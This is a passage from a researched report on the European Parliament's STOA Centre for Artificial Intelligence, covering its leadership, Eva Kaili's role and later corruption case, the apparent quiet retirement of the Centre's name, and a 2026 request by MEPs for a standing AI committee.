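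STOA counted more than 3,800 participants at its events in 2021 and over 233,000 views of its blog and website, but these figures do not fill the gap because they cover all its subjects and do not separate MEPs from the public. It also listed the laws to which each study was relevant, but this shows only how STOA hoped the study would be used. A citation in a resolution would be better evidence. The 2017 resolution on robotics cites STOA's study of cyber-physical systems, but that study came out three and a half years before the Centre was founded, and nothing comparable has turned up for the Centre's own work.

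## Who led the Centre, and what became of it?

Eva Kaili was the Centre's main advocate, and several biographies call her its chair. Searches found no Parliament document naming her or anyone else as chair. The Centre's name seems to have disappeared from the Parliament's own texts after October 2022, with no sign of a decision to close or rename it.

### Kaili's offices

Kaili is a Greek politician who sat with the centre-left S&D group. She worked as a journalist and newscaster, then spent five years in the Greek parliament before becoming an MEP in 2014, according to IAPP's *Eva Kaili*, a speaker biography published by an association of privacy professionals. She chaired STOA from 2017 to 2021, so she already held the post when the Panel created the Centre.

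In January 2022 the Parliament elected her as one of its 14 Vice-Presidents. STOA was one of her many duties, which also included the Parliament's computer systems, business associations, the UN and the Middle East. She no longer chaired the Panel, but she remained a member because of her new office.

Kaili also chaired INAB, the board of outside advisers, "on behalf of STOA". STOA's annual report for 2021, published in July 2022, gives her title there as Vice-President. She seems, then, to have kept chairing INAB after giving up the Panel's chair, unless STOA had simply updated her title.

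Her documented work for the Centre was mostly public speaking. She announced it in January 2020 and discussed international cooperation with Anthony Gooch of the OECD in the first podcast of 2021. In October 2022 Lekaviciute wrote that the two would appear together again, in an episode on AI and the risks for democracy.

### Did Kaili chair the Centre?

The title of Centre chair comes from sources outside the Parliament. Boston Global Forum's *Eva Kaili participated at the AI International Accord Committee* (2021) calls her chair of both STOA and the Centre. Biographies published by IAPP and Fortune Greece, written after she became Vice-President, use almost identical wording to describe her as the first woman to chair both bodies. Wikipedia's article *Eva Kaili* also lists the Centre post.

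The four texts are probably not independent. Conference organisers usually get a biography from the speaker's office, and Wikipedia's editors may have relied on one of these biographies. "First woman" is also an odd description for the chair of such a young body. Kaili was running STOA when the Panel founded the Centre, so if she chaired the Centre at all, she was presumably the first person to do so. The phrase makes more sense for STOA, which dates from 1987, and the biography's writer may have added the Centre to an existing sentence.

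STOA's annual report for 2021 names a chair for INAB and a coordinator for the European Science-Media Hub, but its chapter on the Centre names nobody. Kaili signed her preamble to the report as former STOA chair and Vice-President. Lekaviciute's post opens by describing the Centre but calls Kaili only the Vice-President responsible for STOA.

Most likely, Kaili spoke for the Centre because it belonged to the Panel she chaired, and she or her staff described this as chairing the Centre. If so, the role would have passed to the next STOA chair, Christian Ehler, though no text found so far calls him chair of the Centre. The Panel may instead have given Kaili the post in December 2019. The minutes of that meeting would show whether it did.

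Formally, the Panel as a whole was in charge, since EPTA describes it as politically responsible for all of STOA's work.

### The other politicians and officials

The following people held the main posts above the Centre. The gaps are offices whose holders searches have not identified.

| Post | At the end of 2021 | During 2022 | From October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vice-President responsible for STOA | Ewa Kopacz | Eva Kaili, until December | Victor Negrescu |
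| STOA chair | Eva Kaili | Christian Ehler (probably) | Christian Ehler |
| First vice-chair | Christian Ehler | – | Lina Gálvez |
| Second vice-chair | Ivars Ijabs | – | Ivars Ijabs |
| Head of the Scientific Foresight Unit | Theo Karapiperis | Karapiperis to 30 April, then Marcus Scheuren | Marcus Scheuren (probably) |

Kopacz, a Polish MEP from the centre-right EPP group, presided over the October 2019 meeting where the Panel elected its leaders, according to Kuljanic and Millar. She was on the Panel when it created the Centre, but nothing shows what she thought of it. In her introduction to the annual report for 2021, she listed AI among the technologies STOA should watch and praised the Hub's work on misinformation, but she did not mention the Centre.

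Ehler, a German EPP member, and Ijabs, a Latvian from the liberal Renew group, sat on the STOA Bureau, so they probably saw the proposal for the Centre before the rest of the Panel. Kaili thanked both in her preamble for their work with STOA in general. There is no record of anything either did specifically for the Centre.

Karapiperis ran the Scientific Foresight Unit. The staff list in the annual report gives the date he left but not the date he started, so it does not prove that he was already in charge in December 2019. His successor, Scheuren, arrived on 1 May 2022, more than two years after the Centre was founded.

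More is known about the officials who wrote about the Centre. Mihalis Kritikos wrote about its launch before he left the unit on 17 May 2021. Andrés García Higuera covered the OECD partnership, and Philip Boucher covered the first podcasts and INAB's debate on the AI Act. Staff at the Hub, which Svetla Tanova-Encke coordinated, also made a short promotional video about the Centre. These officials may also have done much of the Centre's daily work, but writing blog posts about it is not evidence that they did.

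### Kaili's arrest and the case against her

On 9 December 2022 Belgian police arrested Kaili in an investigation into whether Qatar, Morocco and Mauritania had paid MEPs and staff for influence in the Parliament. Her political group expelled her that month, and the Parliament removed her as Vice-President. Brezar (2025) reported in the Euronews article *Three years on, former MEP Kaili still awaits trial* that the police said they had found €150,000 in cash at her home. She spent four months in pre-trial detention and was then under house arrest until May 2023. She did not stand for re-election in 2024.

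Kaili faces charges of corruption, money laundering and participation in a criminal organisation. She has consistently denied them all. Her partner, Francesco Giorgi, admitted taking bribes but said that she was not directly involved. Qatar and Morocco also deny the allegations.

Much of the legal argument has been about how the investigators worked. Kaili's lawyers say the investigation breached her parliamentary immunity from its start in July 2022. The Parliament, a civil party in the case, asked the judges to reject her appeal, according to Belga's *Qatargate*. In February 2026 the Brussels Court of Appeal found no breach of immunity, rejected most of the defence's objections and let the investigation continue. LaPresse's *Qatargate court of appeal rules immunity remains intact investigation may continue* (2026) adds that the defendants could still raise some points at any trial.

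The investigation was still open in September 2026, when Belgian police questioned a former European commissioner, Dimitris Avramopoulos. Euractiv's *Qatargate : la police belge interroge un ancien commissaire grec* describes Kaili and Giorgi as main suspects. In October Kaili called the affair a judicial scandal and said a court in Milan had shelved the case after looking at the same evidence. According to Newpost's *Εύα Καϊλή* (2026), she also said that several of the Belgian officials responsible had resigned or been replaced. The Milan decision concerned the Italian part of the affair and did not end the Belgian investigation.

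The alleged bribery was about resolutions on human rights in Qatar and visa-free travel for its citizens. None of these reports connects it with the Centre.

### What happened to the name

The Parliament still used the Centre's name for most of 2022. The name appears in the February edition of the repository, the annual report in July and Lekaviciute's post of 19 October, the latest Parliament text found that uses it. Too few later texts have been found to show when the Parliament dropped the name. Kaili was arrested seven weeks after the post, but no source gives her arrest as a reason for the change.

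In June 2024 the European Science-Media Hub summarised five years of STOA's work on AI without mentioning the Centre, but the text was very short, so the omission might mean little. STOA's web page *AI-related activities* is better evidence of what became of the Centre. STOA wrote it after the AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and was still using it in April 2026.

The web page contains part of the Centre's old description, evidently edited to remove the Centre. In 2022 Lekaviciute wrote that the Centre aimed to improve "the quality and coherence of discussion and policy-making" on AI while the EU sought influence over global standards. The page has the same aim in nearly the same words but attributes it to STOA.

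Other changes are substantive. The page offers "an overview of studies, events and information", but no longer mentions a platform for dialogue, which the Centre was meant to be. Under international cooperation, it cites EPTA, including that network's 2024 report on AI and democracy, but not the partnership with the OECD network. It also credits the AIDA committee for the Parliament's part in regulating AI, which makes the Centre's omission look deliberate.

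EPTA's entry for the European Parliament, by contrast, is weak evidence that the Centre still exists. In November 2026 it still described the Centre in the present tense, as a provider of expertise and "numerous resources" on AI. But most of the entry closely follows STOA's annual report for 2021, and its "recent examples" of studies are about five years old. Somebody must have edited the entry after Scheuren became head of unit in May 2022, but it looks as though nobody has revised the passage on the Centre since about then.

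The Panel may have voted to close the Centre, or STOA may have just stopped using the name. The second seems more likely. If the Centre had no staff or budget of its own, as the 2021 report suggests, STOA could end it by removing the name from its website. The Panel had appointed INAB only until the end of the 2019–2024 term, so INAB would have lapsed then unless the new Panel renewed it. The Centre would then have lost its main group of outside advisers.

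STOA itself has continued. Filote and Furman (2024) reported in *Linking tech, science & policy* that the new Panel first met on 24 October 2024 and re-elected Ehler as chair. Gálvez, who became first vice-chair, had spoken in both series of the Centre's podcasts. The European Science-Media Hub's *European Parliament's Science and Technology Panel (STOA) elects its leaders* (2024) names Negrescu, a Romanian S&D member, as the Vice-President responsible for STOA. He and Ehler each introduced the annual report that STOA published in July 2025. The Panel chose its leaders for two and a half years, so they should still be in office at the end of 2026, and a new election is due soon afterwards. Searches have not found who was responsible for STOA between Kaili's removal and Negrescu's appointment.

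### The request for a standing committee

In 2026 a group of MEPs asked the Parliament for a standing committee on artificial intelligence, a much stronger body than the Centre. Guzenina, Picierno, Negrescu and colleagues (2026) sent their letter, *Request for the Establishment of a Standing Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, to the Parliament's President and the chairs of its political groups, who together propose new committees to the plenary. The letter is undated but cites a news article from 20 April 2026.

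Its 45 signatories argue that Europe does good research on AI but lags behind the United States and China in investment and in bringing products to market. They also worry about lost jobs, who is accountable when a medical system makes a wrong diagnosis, and weapons that choose their own targets. They want a permanent committee on AI and robotics to follow the technology, strengthen parliamentary oversight, develop a European strategy and see that the rules are updated in time. They expect other committees to object to losing work, and reply that the new committee would coordinate this work without replacing it. They also cite foreign examples, such as a select committee on AI in the Australian Senate and Singapore's National AI Council.

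The call for coordination recalls Kaili's speech at the Centre's launch. The signatories include Negrescu, the Vice-President responsible for STOA, but they mention neither STOA nor the Centre. Perhaps they did not consider an advisory panel relevant, since STOA, unlike a standing committee, cannot amend draft laws.

It's hard to tell how much support the idea has. The signatories include five Vice-Presidents, members of four political groups and one MEP who belongs to none, but they are only 45 of the Parliament's 720 Members. Ehler, Gálvez and Ijabs did not sign, but they may never have seen the letter.
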